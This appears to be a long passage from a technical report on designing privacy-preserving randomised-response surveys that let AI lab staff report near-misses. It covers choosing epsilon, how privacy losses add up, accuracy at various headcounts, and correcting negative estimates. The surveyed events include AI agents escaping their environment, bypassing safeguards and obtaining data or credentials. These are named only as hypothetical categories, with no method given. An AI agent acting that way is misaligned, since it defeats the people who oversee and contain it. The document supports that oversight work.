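A single yes/no question with symmetric randomised response is the best choice for a first survey. It has the smallest error of any locally private design, and staff can check it with two coins. The lab should publish p and q beforehand so anyone can redo the correction.

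If the lab needs to know what kind of near-miss people saw, it should use k-ary randomised response with no more than five answers, including "none", and accept about twice the error on the overall rate. Subset selection becomes worth its extra complexity at around eight answers, but dividing forty witnesses among that many would leave so few per answer that even the better method could hardly produce useful estimates.

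A capped count is hard to justify at a lab where most people see no near-misses. If the collector does need the average number per person, the one-bit method with a cap of two or three estimates it most accurately. The published result should then state the cap, since the true average may be higher.

Hard garbling is worth considering when staff would refuse to toss coins or would ignore the result. The survey should then not record team or shift, so that nobody can identify a witness by elimination. It should also tell staff plainly that the system protects a "yes" but exposes a "no". If a "no" could hurt someone, the system can apply the symmetric probabilities itself, so that respondents don't have to toss coins and ε stays finite for what the collector receives.

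## Setting the privacy level

Symmetric randomised response works at any ε, so whoever runs the survey has to choose a value. This is hard because few people have an intuition for what a given value means. The choice gets easier if the surveyor translates ε into something staff might fear, such as a manager getting hold of the survey file and finding a recorded "yes" beside someone's name.

### What a manager can conclude from one "yes"

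As the definition implies, one recorded answer can multiply an observer's odds by at most e^ε. If the manager already gives a probability s that this person saw a near-miss, a recorded "yes" therefore raises the suspicion to at most

s / (s + (1 − s)e^(−ε)).

*Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* (Kazan, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) proves a bound of this form for differential privacy in general. Some methods of adding noise never reach the bound, but symmetric randomised response always does, so the figures below are what a manager who knows the design should believe.

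| ε | Odds rise by a factor of | Starting at 4% | Starting at 20% | Starting at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 10% | 40% | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 24% | 65% | 88% |
| 3 | 20 | 46% | 83% | 95% |
| 4 | 55 | 69% | 93% | 98% |

A recorded "no" lowers the odds by the same factor. At ε = 1, it takes a suspicion of 50% down to 27%.

Plausible deniability fades quickly as ε grows. In the invented lab at ε = 1, the file would contain about 29 true "yes" answers and 258 false ones. At ε = 4, it would contain about 39 true ones and only 17 false, so the manager would know that anyone who blamed chance for their "yes" was probably lying.

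### Which starting suspicion to plan for

The 4% column applies to someone who knows only the lab-wide rate. A manager usually knows more, because records such as a shift roster can narrow down who saw an incident. If one of five people on shift must have seen the agent escape, the manager starts at 20% for each of them. A remark in a meeting or a nervous message could raise that to 50% for one person.

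Kazan and colleagues also calculate that a recorded "yes" raises the manager's suspicion by the most percentage points when that suspicion starts at 1/(1 + e^(ε/2)). This is a rise from 38% to 62% at ε = 1 and from 12% to 88% at ε = 4. A loose privacy level therefore does the most damage to people the manager had hardly suspected.

Another way to choose ε is to consider when a manager would act. If managers act once they think it more likely than not that someone was the witness, a manager who starts at 4% will act on a recorded "yes" only if ε exceeds 3.2. For a manager who starts at 20%, the limit is 1.4. A manager who starts at 50% will act on any recorded "yes", however small ε is, so the survey can't protect the person they suspect.

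Almost any design looks safe if a lab assumes that a manager's initial suspicion of an employee is only 4%. The lab should probably plan for 20% to 50%, since the people most at risk from a leaked file are those who were near an incident. Above that range, the survey adds little to the manager's suspicion. At ε = 1, a manager who is already 90% sure would become 96% sure.

### Several surveys and several questions

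When the same person answers more than once, the simplest composition rule is to add up the values of ε. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near and Darais, 2023), a draft written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example of ten analyses at ε = 0.1, which have a combined ε of at most 1.

Four quarterly surveys at ε = 1 therefore add up to 4 over a year. That total is the worst case, and it applies to someone whose true answer is the same every quarter, such as an engineer on the monitoring team who always has something to report. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) calculates how often two randomised answers reach their worst case. By the same method, there is a 29% chance that all four of this engineer's records read "yes", which raises the odds by the full factor of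 55, and a 42% chance that three do, which raises them by a factor of 7.4. The odds don't change in 23% of cases and fall in the remaining 6%.

Most staff will see a near-miss in at most one quarter. If their true answers are independent across quarters, only that quarter's record reveals anything about what they saw, so the privacy loss for that near-miss is still limited to ε = 1. The lab should state which period its ε covers, since ε = 1 per year is a stronger guarantee than ε = 1 per quarter.

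A survey with five yes/no questions, each at ε = 1, has a total ε of 5, so the odds can rise by a factor of 148. The risk is greatest when the questions concern the same event. Someone whose true answer to "Did you report it?" is "yes" must also have seen it, so each answer gives more evidence about whether they saw it. Keeping the total at 1 would mean giving each question ε = 0.2, and the randomiser would then keep the true answer only 55% of the time.

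Tighter rules exist for adding up privacy losses. In an example from Kazan and colleagues, an observer starts with a belief of 50% and sees a series of results, each at ε = 0.05. Under simple addition, the observer's belief could pass 80% after 28 results. Under the tightest rule, that point comes after 96 results, but there is a small chance that the belief exceeds the bound. The tighter rules would help little with only four surveys a year.

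Asking each person less often gives more accurate estimates for the same yearly privacy loss. If the lab surveys a different random quarter of its staff every three months, everyone answers once a year and can do so at ε = 1. The standard error of each quarterly estimate is then about half what it would be if everyone answered every quarter at ε = 0.25.

### Reusing a stored answer

Adding fresh noise to each answer weakens privacy when an employee answers the same question repeatedly. If an employee whose true answer is "yes" answers twenty times at ε = 1, about fifteen of the records will read "yes", and anyone who sees them all can be nearly certain of the truth. Memoisation prevents this. The device randomises the answer once, stores the result, and sends it every time, so twenty copies reveal no more than one. Google's RAPPOR, a now-retired system for collecting browsing data from Chrome,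 used stored answers. LinkedIn applies a related idea to totals. Damien Desfontaines's *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy* reports that a marketer who repeats a query on the same day gets the same noisy result, and so can't average the noise away.

A near-miss survey can use memoisation within a quarter. If an employee submits the form twice, or if the developer and a regulator both ask about the same quarter, the device should send the stored answer.

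Reusing a stored answer works badly from one quarter to the next, because the true answer can change. The device could keep sending the January answer, but the survey would then keep measuring January. Or it could store two randomised answers, one to send when the truth is "yes" and one for "no". A person who saw nothing in two quarters would then send the same answer both times, so if someone sends different answers, the collector knows for certain that they saw a near-miss in one of those quarters. At ε = 1, that would happen to 61% of the people whose true answer changed. This design has no finite ε, so each new quarter needs fresh noise, and the lab has to accept that the privacy losses add up.

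### When several colleagues saw the same event

The guarantee limits what a person's own record reveals, but a manager can still learn about that person from colleagues' records. Suppose six people were on shift, and the manager knows that all six would have seen an agent escape and thinks there is a 50% chance that one did. If an agent did escape, there is a 49% chance at ε = 1 that at least five of the six records read "yes", which would raise the manager's belief to 98% or more. The manager would then also conclude that each of the six saw the escape, including anyone whose own record reads "no".

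This doesn't break the guarantee, because the manager would have learned almost as much from the other five if one of the six had refused to take part. Near and Darais warn that differential privacy doesn't prevent inferences about a person that others could make without that person's data. Schmutte and Yoder (2022) state in *Information Design for Differential Privacy* that the guarantee is equivalent to a limit on how far an observer's belief about one person can move, but only if the observer regards people's answers as independent. Kazan and colleagues give contagious disease as a case where independence may be unreasonable. Near-misses are another, since people who work side by side tend to see the same events.

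Answers can also be linked because only one person can be the witness. In the earlier example, a manager knows that exactly one of five people saw the escape. With the two coins, a recorded "yes" from one person raises the probability that they are the witness from 20% to 43%. If the other four answers are all recorded as "no", the probability rises to the 69% given earlier. Moving the witness from one person to another changes two true answers, so the odds between those two people can shift by a factor of up to e^(2ε).

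Linked answers can harm a team that agreed to keep the escape quiet, because the survey may expose all its members together. If the team has already reported the escape, the manager learns nothing new. Limiting the combined privacy loss for six people to 1 would require an ε of about 0.17 per person, which would make the estimate useless. Omitting team and shift from the file helps only if it also omits names, because a manager with names can find the team and shift in the roster.

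### Values in use elsewhere

A lab might hope to copy a value from a company with more experience. Desfontaines lists real deployments with their published settings. In these, the noise goes in before the data leaves the user's device:

| Deployment | ε | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, time spent in Windows apps | 1.672 | One user, six hours |
| Apple, types of health data in use | 2 | One user, one day |
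| Apple, popular emojis | 4 | One user, one day |
| Apple, websites that drain power or crash Safari | 8 | One user, one day |
| Google, new words typed on its Gboard keyboard | 10 | One word, with up to 60 words per user in 60 days |
| Apple, new words typed on its keyboard | 16 | One user, one day |

At ε = 16, the odds can rise by a factor of almost nine million, so the formal guarantee provides little protection by itself. Apple also strips identifiers and shuffles the reports, but these ε values don't account for those steps. Google combines the Gboard reports so that the totals have a much stronger central guarantee of ε = 0.32.

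The periods are short, so the losses add up. Microsoft's privacy loss can reach 6.7 a day. *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12* (2017) found that Apple kept the loss for each item of data within the usual range, but the daily loss exceeded what theorists generally accept, and the total for a device might have had no limit.

These values are a poor guide for a lab, partly because some of them protect data such as emoji preferences, which rarely put anyone's job at risk if leaked. Desfontaines also warns against comparing organisations by ε alone, because the figures cover different units and don't account for who can see the data or how long a company keeps it. *On Heuristic Models, Assumptions, and Parameters* (2022) quotes an interview study by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues in which some practitioners admitted that their ε was completely arbitrary.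 Even so, *A Community-Driven Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (Altman, Ayalde and colleagues, 2025) reports that engineers are starting to treat the few published values as benchmarks. It proposes that NIST host a public registry, building on one that already has more than 30 entries.

NIST's guidance doesn't set a value of ε for labs to adopt. In the 2023 draft, Near and Darais wrote that, by current consensus, an ε of 1 or less gives strong protection in most real situations, but that the position above 1 is less clear. Many deployments use values up to 20, and experiments have shown that values near 20 don't always protect people in practice. The draft listed the choice of ε as an open question. NIST published the final version in March (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025). In NIST's announcement, Gary Howarth, one of its authors, said there was "no simple answer for how to balance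 privacy with usefulness" and that users must settle the matter each time. He added that small groups stand out and may need more noise. In a staff survey, the noise in each answer doesn't depend on team size, but a manager starts with a higher suspicion about each member of a team of five than about each member of a larger team.

### How well people understand ε

Staff can't weigh a privacy guarantee they don't understand. In *Models Matter*, Smart, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2024) tested explanations of local and central differential privacy, using a fictional non-profit that collects medical records. They interviewed 24 US residents and then surveyed 698 people online. Participants judged whether five groups could learn their medical history: hackers, police with a court order, the non-profit's employees, its partner organisations, and readers of its charts.

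In the interviews, five of the eight people who saw diagrams called them confusing. The most promising format was a table like a nutrition label, with a row for each onlooker. Telling people only that the data is randomly changed before it is sent did not give them accurate expectations, but adding a short account of this process to the table did increase their trust. One participant said "I can't blame the chicken," comparing the data to a rotten egg from an unknown hen, which is a fair description of plausible deniability.

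Smart and colleagues assumed a small ε and used a label to tell people that employees "will not be able to see your information". The same label would be too strong a promise at a lab, because a manager who couldn't see the true answer could still go from 20% to 65% sure of it at ε = 2.

*What Are the Chances* (Nanayakkara, Smart and colleagues, 2023) tested ways of explaining ε itself. Explanations that gave people the odds worked better than ones that showed sample outputs. People who learned about ε were also more willing to share their data than people who read a standard explanation of differential privacy, and their willingness fell as the protection weakened. A lab that chooses weaker protection and explains it honestly should therefore expect fewer people to take part. The experiment used an imaginary workplace scenario in which employees say whether they feel supported by their manager,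 and staff whose own jobs are at stake may react differently.

In Kazan and colleagues' version of the same workplace scenario, the manager receives noisy totals at ε = 0.1. Their sample notice tells employees that even if they are the only one to answer "no", the manager will not be certain of it, and that the manager's belief is unlikely to change by more than 2%. A locally private survey can't offer so strong a guarantee, because adding noise at ε = 0.1 to every answer would give a standard error of about 32 percentage points for 1,000 staff.

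### Strict or loose

The argument for an ε of about 1 starts with who collects the answers. A developer that runs the survey itself holds a file of named answers from its own staff, as well as the rosters and chat logs that raise its initial suspicion. An employee could lose a career in a small industry. Privacy losses also add up each quarter, and the lab cannot take back a recorded answer if less friendly management arrives. *Escalation of Commitment* (2024) quotes Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, on an Apple system with an ε of 14: "Anything much bigger than one is not a very reassuring guarantee."

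Those who would accept an ε of 2 or 3 can reply that staff take a risk for nothing if the estimate is too noisy to use. Going from ε = 1 to ε = 2 cuts the standard error for 1,000 staff from about 3 percentage points to 1.3, a large difference when the true rate is 4%. A near-miss often involves no wrongdoing, so a manager who learns of a "yes" may not care. The suspicion table also assumes that someone hostile obtains the file, and using an outside collector that deletes names could make that unlikely. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (2025) argues more generally that privacy is hard to quantify under any definition, and that fixing on particular values of ε puts people off a useful technique or pushes them towards arrangements that require dubious trust.

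The disagreement is mostly about who could ever see a named record. Deleting names and using an outside collector protect staff only as long as people keep their promises. An ε of about 1 seems right if the employer collects the answers. An outside body that managers cannot compel to hand over the file could reasonably go up to 2. At ε = 3, a "yes" raises a 20% suspicion to 83%, and staff could fairly call the promise of deniability misleading. A lab that finds ε = 2 too noisy should change the survey design before raising ε further.

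### A procedure for choosing

Pathiraja and Reiter (2026), in *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy by Bounding Adversaries' Odds*, suggest choosing ε by limiting how far an observer's odds can rise. The organisation sets a limit for each starting point, converts each limit into an ε, and uses the smallest. In their formula, ε is half the logarithm of the factor by which the odds may rise. This is because their definition compares data with and without a person, so changing a "no" to a "yes" counts as two steps. Local differential privacy compares the two answers directly, so here ε is the whole logarithm.

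A lab could begin by listing who might see a named record and what they would already know. For each of them it sets a ceiling, preferably with staff representatives in the room:

| Observer | Starting suspicion | Ceiling | Permitted factor | Largest ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows only the lab-wide rate | 4% | 20% | 6 | 1.8 |
| Knows the five people on shift | 20% | 50% | 4 | 1.4 |
| Already half suspects one person | 50% | 75% | 3 | 1.1 |

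The smallest value of ε is 1.1, which is the value for the two-coin method. The ceilings are invented, and a lab that chose different ones would get a different answer. The ceilings apply to an observer who sees only one record. If a manager can see the whole file and knows that exactly one person in a group was the witness, the lab should halve ε, which would roughly double the standard error.

Next, the lab decides what period the limit covers and divides ε by the number of answers each person will give in that period. If the lab asks one question each quarter, a quarterly limit is defensible, provided it also tells staff the yearly total. That total most affects people who see near-misses all the time, but a "yes" from a member of the monitoring team reveals little.

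The lab should only then check whether the estimate would be accurate enough to use. If not, it can ask fewer questions, survey people less often, or drop the plan. It must settle these choices before any answers arrive because, as Schmutte and Yoder point out, tuning the method to the data can invalidate the privacy guarantee. It should also publish ε, the switching probabilities and the period. The experts interviewed for *We Need a Standard* (2025), a study of what organisations should disclose about differential privacy, agreed that ε belonged on a disclosure label.

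For a quarterly survey with the two coins, the notice to staff could read:

> We randomly change some answers before we record them. The chance that our record will read "yes" is 3 in 4 if you saw a near-miss and 1 in 4 if you did not. Nobody can tell for certain from your record alone what you saw, but it gives a hint. Someone who thought there was a 20% chance that you saw a near-miss could raise that to 43% after seeing a "yes", and someone who thought 50% could raise it to 75%. If you answer every quarter, a person who sees all your records can learn more. We cannot hide what your colleagues' answers suggest about an event you all saw.

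Nobody has tested this wording. A lab could try it on a few dozen staff and ask them, as Smart and colleagues did, who they think could learn their answer. If many reply "no one", the lab should rewrite the notice before sending out the survey.

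## How accurate the estimate is with a few hundred or a few thousand staff

Once a lab has chosen ε, the accuracy of a yes/no survey depends mainly on how many people answer. At ε = 1, the estimate for the invented lab of 1,000 staff is typically off by three percentage points. That is accurate enough to rule out that a fifth of the staff saw a near-miss, but not to distinguish 4% from zero. With ε = 2 or several thousand staff, the estimate of the overall rate becomes usable, but an estimate for a single team rarely is.

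### Noise and sampling

The error has the two parts given earlier. The noise adds a variance of e^ε/(n(e^ε − 1)²). If the lab asks only some of its staff, sampling adds a variance of π(1 − π)/n, where π is the true rate. This sampling formula is for a small sample from a large workforce. When n people out of N answer, the sampling variance is multiplied by (N − n)/(N − 1), which is zero if everyone answers. The formula also assumes that the lab picks respondents at random, but people who decline to answer are not a random group.

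Real headcounts cover a wide range. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), which took the figure from the company's registration filing. OpenAI's British arm averaged 110 staff in 2025, according to Ingham (2026), in *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*. A single safety team could easily be smaller than that. If everyone answers, the standard errors in percentage points are:

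| Staff | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 3 | ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.6 | 4.3 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| 300 | 5.5 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 3.0 | 1.35 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| 3,000 | 1.75 | 0.78 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| 5,300 | 1.3 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.19 |

Halving the error takes four times as many staff. Raising ε from 1 to 2 reduces the error as much as having five times as many staff, so a lab with a noisy estimate will be tempted to loosen the privacy protection.

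At ε = 1, the estimate for the invented lab is 40 witnesses, give or take 30. An office of 110 people with the same 4% rate would have four or five witnesses, and the noise would be about ten in either direction.

The error, in number of people, grows with the square root of the number surveyed, so a lab gains accuracy by leaving out staff who could not have seen anything. If all 40 witnesses are among the 300 people who run or monitor agents, surveying only those 300 gives an estimate of 40, plus or minus 17. The drawback is that a manager would start with a 13% suspicion of each person surveyed instead of 4%, and at ε = 1, seeing a recorded "yes" would raise it to 30% instead of 10%.

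Sampling adds little to the error at ε = 1, but at ε = 4 a random sample of 1,000 from a much larger workforce would have a standard error of 0.76 points, compared with 0.44 from the privacy noise alone. For a true rate of 4%, sampling contributes more of the error than the privacy noise once ε exceeds about 3.3. Beyond that point, a lab gains more by surveying everyone than by raising ε.

### How many answers a lab needs

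A 95% margin of error is about 1.96 standard errors. To get a margin of two percentage points from noise alone, a lab therefore needs

n = (1.96 / 0.02)² × e^ε / (e^ε − 1)².

Detecting a change is harder, because both surveys contain noise and the variance of the difference is twice that of a single estimate. Suppose the true rate rises from 3% to 6%. The usual standards for such a comparison are a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed and an 80% chance of detecting a real change. To meet them, each survey needs

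n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × e^ε / ((e^ε − 1)² × 0.03²).

The table also gives the larger numbers needed when the answers come from a random sample of a much bigger workforce. The sampling row for the margin is based on an assumed true rate of 4%.

| Aim | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 3 | ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin of 2 points, everyone answers | 8,800 | 1,740 | 530 | 180 |
| Margin of 2 points, random sample | 9,200 | 2,100 | 900 | 550 |
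| Rise from 3% to 6%, everyone answers | 16,100 | 3,160 | 960 | 330 |
| Rise from 3% to 6%, random samples | 16,800 | 3,900 | 1,700 | 1,080 |

If people answered honestly, direct questioning would need a random sample of about 370 people for the two-point margin and about 750 per survey for the rise.

At ε = 1, the invented lab has an 11% chance of detecting the doubling, and a 24% chance that its second estimate is lower than its first even though near-misses have doubled. At ε = 2 these chances are 35% and 6%, and at ε = 3 the lab would detect the doubling 82% of the time. The smallest rise it could detect with 80% probability is 12 points at ε = 1 and just over 5 points at ε = 2. A company of Anthropic's size would have a 36% chance of detecting the doubling at ε = 1 and a 95% chance at ε = 2.

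The number of witnesses can rise without a rise in the number of events, so the lab would have to check even a clear result against its logs.

### What a trusted collector could achieve

Much of this error comes from not trusting anyone with the true answers. Under central differential privacy, staff answer truthfully to a collector, who adds noise only to the published total. One person's answer changes the total by at most one, so the collector has to hide a difference of only one, which it can do by adding a random integer k with probability proportional to e^(−ε|k|). Changing one person's true answer then makes any published total at most e^ε times as likely, the same limit the local method puts on each record.

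The noise added to the published total has variance 2e^ε/(e^ε − 1)², regardless of the lab's size. At ε = 1, the total is typically off by 1.4 people, or 0.14 percentage points for a lab with 1,000 staff. For the same lab, the local method is typically off by 30 people, because each respondent adds separate noise and the collector's total includes all of it.

| Staff | Local, ε = 1 | Trusted collector, ε = 1 | Ratio |
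|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.6 | 1.4 | 7 |
| 300 | 5.5 | 0.45 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 3.0 | 0.14 | 22 |
| 3,000 | 1.75 | 0.045 | 39 |
| 5,300 | 1.3 | 0.026 | 51 |

At every ε, the standard error of the local estimate is √(n/2) times that of a trusted collector's estimate. A large lab gets a more accurate local estimate than a small one, but it also loses proportionally more accuracy by not using a trusted collector. To detect the rise from 3% to 6% at ε = 1, a trusted collector would need fewer than 200 staff, compared with 16,100 for the local method.

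Raising ε is a poor way to recover the lost accuracy, because it weakens privacy. To match the trusted collector's accuracy at ε = 1, the invented lab would need a local ε of about 6.3. At that level, a recorded "yes" makes the odds a manager would give that the employee's true answer is "yes" 545 times higher. A later section describes arrangements that require only partial trust in someone and can recover much of the lost accuracy.

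### Why a better randomiser would not close the gap

A better way of randomising each answer might bring the estimate closer to the accuracy a trusted collector could achieve, but only to a limited extent. John Duchi, Michael Jordan and Martin Wainwright proved that this limit applies to every possible locally private scheme.

The argument reduces estimation to telling two possibilities apart. If two labs' true rates differ by δ, anyone who could estimate the rate to within less than δ/2 could tell which lab the answers came from. So if the answers from the two labs look too much alike, no estimate can be that accurate.

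Duchi, Jordan and Wainwright (2013), in *Local Privacy, Data Processing Inequalities, and Minimax Rates*, measured the likeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average strength of the evidence that one answer gives for the right lab over the wrong one. They added the divergences in both directions and showed that for one randomised answer the sum is at most

min(4, e^(2ε)) × (e^ε − 1)² × δ².

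When ε is small, this bound on the evidence from one person is close to ε²δ². The evidence from n people is at most n times that, which is too weak to separate the two labs unless δ is at least about 1/(ε√n). The noise a trusted collector adds shrinks much faster, in proportion to 1/(εn), and the bound shows that no local scheme can match that rate.

Two labs might each have 1,000 staff, like the invented lab, but in one nobody ever sees a near-miss, while in the other each person has a 0.9% chance of seeing one. With honest direct answers, the two are easy to tell apart, because the second lab will almost certainly have at least one witness. With locally private answers at ε = 1, the bound implies that no scheme can pick the right lab more than 75% of the time on average.

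The bound leaves room for a better method than symmetric randomised response, which reaches 75% only when the two rates are about four points apart. Pan's exact bound, described earlier, rules out that improvement for unbiased estimates. A biased estimate can have a smaller error when the true rate is close to the value the bias pulls it towards, but the bound of Duchi, Jordan and Wainwright still applies because it makes no assumption about bias.

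Adapting the survey to earlier answers doesn't help either. The bound in *Local Privacy and Minimax Bounds* (Duchi, Jordan and Wainwright, 2013) holds even when the randomising of each answer depends on all the answers recorded before it. For lists of d answers and ε up to ¼, the paper also shows that local privacy cuts the effective sample size from n to about nε²/d, apart from a constant factor, and that a small modification of Warner's method, then almost 50 years old, achieves this optimal rate.

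Randomising answers loses more precision when the event is rare. If half the staff have seen a near-miss, 1,000 randomised answers at ε = 1 give an estimate about as precise as 214 honest direct answers from a random sample. If only 4% have seen one, they match about 40 direct answers. This is because direct questioning becomes more precise as the event becomes rarer, while the noise added by randomising stays the same.

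### Estimates below zero

With so much noise, the correction formula will sometimes produce a negative rate. In the invented lab at ε = 1, the collector expects about 269 recorded "yes" answers even if nobody saw anything, and about 287 with 40 witnesses. Chance alone can easily push the count from 287 to below 269. Publishing zero instead biases the estimate upwards, as mentioned earlier, and in a small group the bias is large:

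| Staff, with 4% witnesses | Chance of a negative estimate | Average estimate after replacing negatives with zero |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 31% | 6.2% |
| 300 | 23% | 4.8% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 4.1% |

Replacing negative estimates with zero creates the most bias when the true rate is zero. If nobody in a group of 100 had ever seen a near-miss, the published rate would still average 3.8%. The bias is a bigger problem when someone later combines the figures, because surveying more groups does not reduce it. Ten groups of 100, each with a true rate of 4%, would average 6.2%. The collector should therefore keep the negative estimates and use them in every later calculation, even if a chart for staff shows them as zero.

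Pinzón, ElSalamouny and colleagues (2026) explain in *Estimating the True Distribution of Data Collected with Randomized Response* that when an answer's true share is close to zero, the standard correction gives a negative figure about half the time, however many people answer. Any method that always returns shares between 0% and 100% must be biased, because when the true share is zero, any error must be upwards, so the estimates average above zero.

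When a question has several possible answers, there is more than one way to remove negative shares from the estimate. Rescaling sets them to zero and shrinks the other shares in proportion until they add up to 100%. Projection finds the valid set of shares closest to the raw estimates by subtracting the same amount from every share that stays positive. Maximum likelihood finds the true shares that would have made the recorded answers most probable. This was usually computed by improving a guess step by step, which took about 7,000 steps in one test by Pinzón and colleagues with 500 possible answers. Their formula finds the exact solution without repeated steps and agrees with one published in 2016.

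For a yes/no question, all three methods come down to replacing a negative estimate with zero. On the five-answer list described earlier, they can disagree a good deal. Here is one invented set of 1,000 records at ε = 1:

| Answer | Records | Raw estimate | Rescaling | Projection | Maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 401 | 98.6% | 92.2% | 96.4% | 94.9% |
| Agent left its environment | 163 | 5.5% | 5.2% | 3.4% | 4.1% |
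| Safeguard bypassed | 150 | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Data or credentials obtained | 155 | 2.4% | 2.2% | 0.2% | 1.0% |
| Something else | 131 | −7.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The overall near-miss rate is 100% minus the estimated share for "none", so the same records give 1.4%, 7.8%, 3.6% or 5.1%, depending on the method. A developer that chose the method after seeing the data could pick the rate it preferred to report.

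Pinzón and colleagues compared the three methods on simulated data, with between 100 and a million people and values of ε from 1 to 10. Projection had the smallest squared error when a few answers accounted for most of the data, and rescaling did best when the answers were spread almost evenly. Maximum likelihood usually fell between the two, so they recommend it when nothing is known about the true shares. A lab can expect most of its staff to answer "none", which favours projection. But the simulations used lists of at least 50 possible answers, and the ranking may not hold for five. The raw estimate is unbiased and seems the safest to publish, along with an explanation of why a share can be negative.

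### Intervals

An estimate this noisy should be reported with an interval. Suppose the invented lab records 287 "yes" answers at ε = 1, which gives an estimate of 3.9%. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a range from −2.0% to 9.9%. A negative rate is impossible, and the normal approximation used to calculate the range is rough for small groups.

The collector can avoid both problems by testing every possible number of witnesses, from 0 to 1,000. If w people saw a near-miss, the recorded "yes" count is the sum of two binomial counts, one from the w witnesses, who each say "yes" with probability p, and one from the other n − w people, who each say "yes" with probability q. For each w, the collector calculates the probability of a count of 287 or higher and the probability of a count of 287 or lower, and rejects w if either is below 2.5%. The remaining values form an exact 95%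 interval, which here runs from 0 to about 100 witnesses. For a team of 100 with 29 recorded "yes" answers, the interval runs from 0 to about 24, so the team learns only that probably no more than a quarter of its members saw something.

Exact intervals can mislead when the count is unusually low. With 245 recorded "yes" answers, the estimate is −5.2% and the interval runs from 0 to 8 witnesses, which is narrow only because the draw was unlucky. With 235, the collector would reject every possible number of witnesses, including zero, and have no interval. If the randomiser works and everyone follows the instructions, a count low enough for that happens at most about once in 40 surveys. An empty interval is therefore a reason to check whether some people ignored the coins and answered "no".

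A Bayesian interval works better in these cases. The collector starts with a prior, which is how plausible each rate seemed before the survey. It multiplies the prior by the probability of the recorded count at each rate, then rescales the result to add up to one. If the prior treats all rates as equally plausible, a count of 287 gives an average of 4.5% and a 95% interval from 0.4% to 10%. A count of 245 gives an interval that reaches about 4%, a much more believable limit than 0.8%.

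A prior with a spread of three percentage points carries as much weight as all 1,000 answers at ε = 1. This can help if the prior is based on logs or earlier surveys, but a developer could choose an optimistic prior to lower the estimate. The developer should commit to a prior before the survey and publish the recorded count with p and q, so that a regulator or a sceptical employee can redo the calculation with a different prior. Publishing the count doesn't weaken the local privacy guarantee, because it is post-processing.

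### Teams and kinds of near-miss

Managers will want to know where the near-misses are. Suppose the invented lab has ten teams of 100 people, each with exactly four witnesses. At ε = 1, each team's estimate has a standard error of 9.6 points. On average, the highest of the ten estimates will be about 19% and the lowest about −11%, although the true figure is 4% for every team. At ε = 2, the extremes are still about 10% and −3%. Any ranking of these teams would reflect only random noise, and a manager who acted on it would punish or praise people for differences that don't exist.

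The lab can reliably detect only large differences between teams. At ε = 1, a team's rate must be 28 percentage points higher than that of the other 900 staff for the lab to have an 80% chance of noticing, assuming the lab chose that team in advance. If the lab checks all ten teams and allows for the extra chances of a false alarm, the gap must be about 37 points.

Breaking the result down by kind of near-miss loses less accuracy, because everyone still contributes to every figure. With the five-answer list and 1,000 staff, the standard error for a rare answer is 4.4 points at ε = 1, compared with 3.0 for a yes/no question. At ε = 2 the errors are 1.6 and 1.35 points, and at ε = 4 they are almost equal. But the shares being measured are also smaller. If 20 people saw an agent leave its environment, the lab is measuring a share of 2% with a standard error of at least 1.6 points, unless it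 accepts an ε above 2.

Asking several separate questions would give less accurate estimates, as the earlier comparison showed. Seeam and colleagues propose a way to avoid this when the answers are related. Each person in a small first group randomises all their answers, dividing ε among them, and the collector uses these to estimate how closely the answers are related. Everyone else randomises their answer to one question, picked at random, using the full ε, and their device generates the remaining answers from that noisy one. In their experiments on synthetic and real data, the method outperformed existing ones, particularly when there were many questions or the answers were strongly related.

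This seems unlikely to work at a lab. If 100 of the 1,000 staff formed the first group and answered three questions at a total ε of 1, each rate from that group would have an error of 30 percentage points, far too large to show how answers to the questions are related. The generated answers also carry no new information about the person who sends them. They add only what comes from the estimated relationship, so they will be wrong if that estimate is wrong.

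### Pooling quarters and labs

Averaging the estimates from four quarters halves the standard error, from 3.0 to 1.5 percentage points for the invented lab at ε = 1. This requires fresh noise each quarter, because the errors in a reused answer would not cancel out. For someone who answers every quarter, the privacy loss adds up to as much as 4 over the year. The annual average also doesn't show when the rate changed. If the rate jumps from 3% to 6% in July, the average is 4.5%.

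Even if a lab pools quarters, it needs years of data to detect that jump. At ε = 1 with the usual standards, a lab of 1,000 would have to compare 16 quarters before the jump with 16 quarters after it. Few of the models or staff from the start of those eight years would still be there at the end. At ε = 2, four quarters on each side would be enough.

A lab that mainly wants an annual figure might do better to ask once about the whole year. With the annual rate of about 15% calculated earlier, a single question at ε = 1 would have an error of 3 points. That is a clearer signal than the 4% with an error of 1.5 points from averaging four quarterly surveys, and the worst-case privacy loss is a quarter as large. The clearer signal depends on different people seeing near-misses each quarter. If the same 40 people see them every time, the annual rate is still only 4%, and averaging the quarterly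 surveys is more accurate.

Pooling answers from several labs does not increase anyone's privacy loss, because each person still answers once. Five labs with 1,000 staff each would have a combined standard error of 1.4 percentage points at ε = 1. Detecting a rise from 3% to 6% across the industry would take about 16,000 staff, or roughly three companies of Anthropic's size. A regulator or outside body would have to get competitors to use the same definition, dates and ε, or at least to publish their switching probabilities so that it could correct each lab's answers separately before combining them.

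The combined figure describes the whole industry, so it may hide a rise at a single lab, which is what a regulator most wants to find. If one of the five labs doubles its rate from 3% to 6% and the others stay the same, the average rises by 0.6 percentage points, which is well within the noise.

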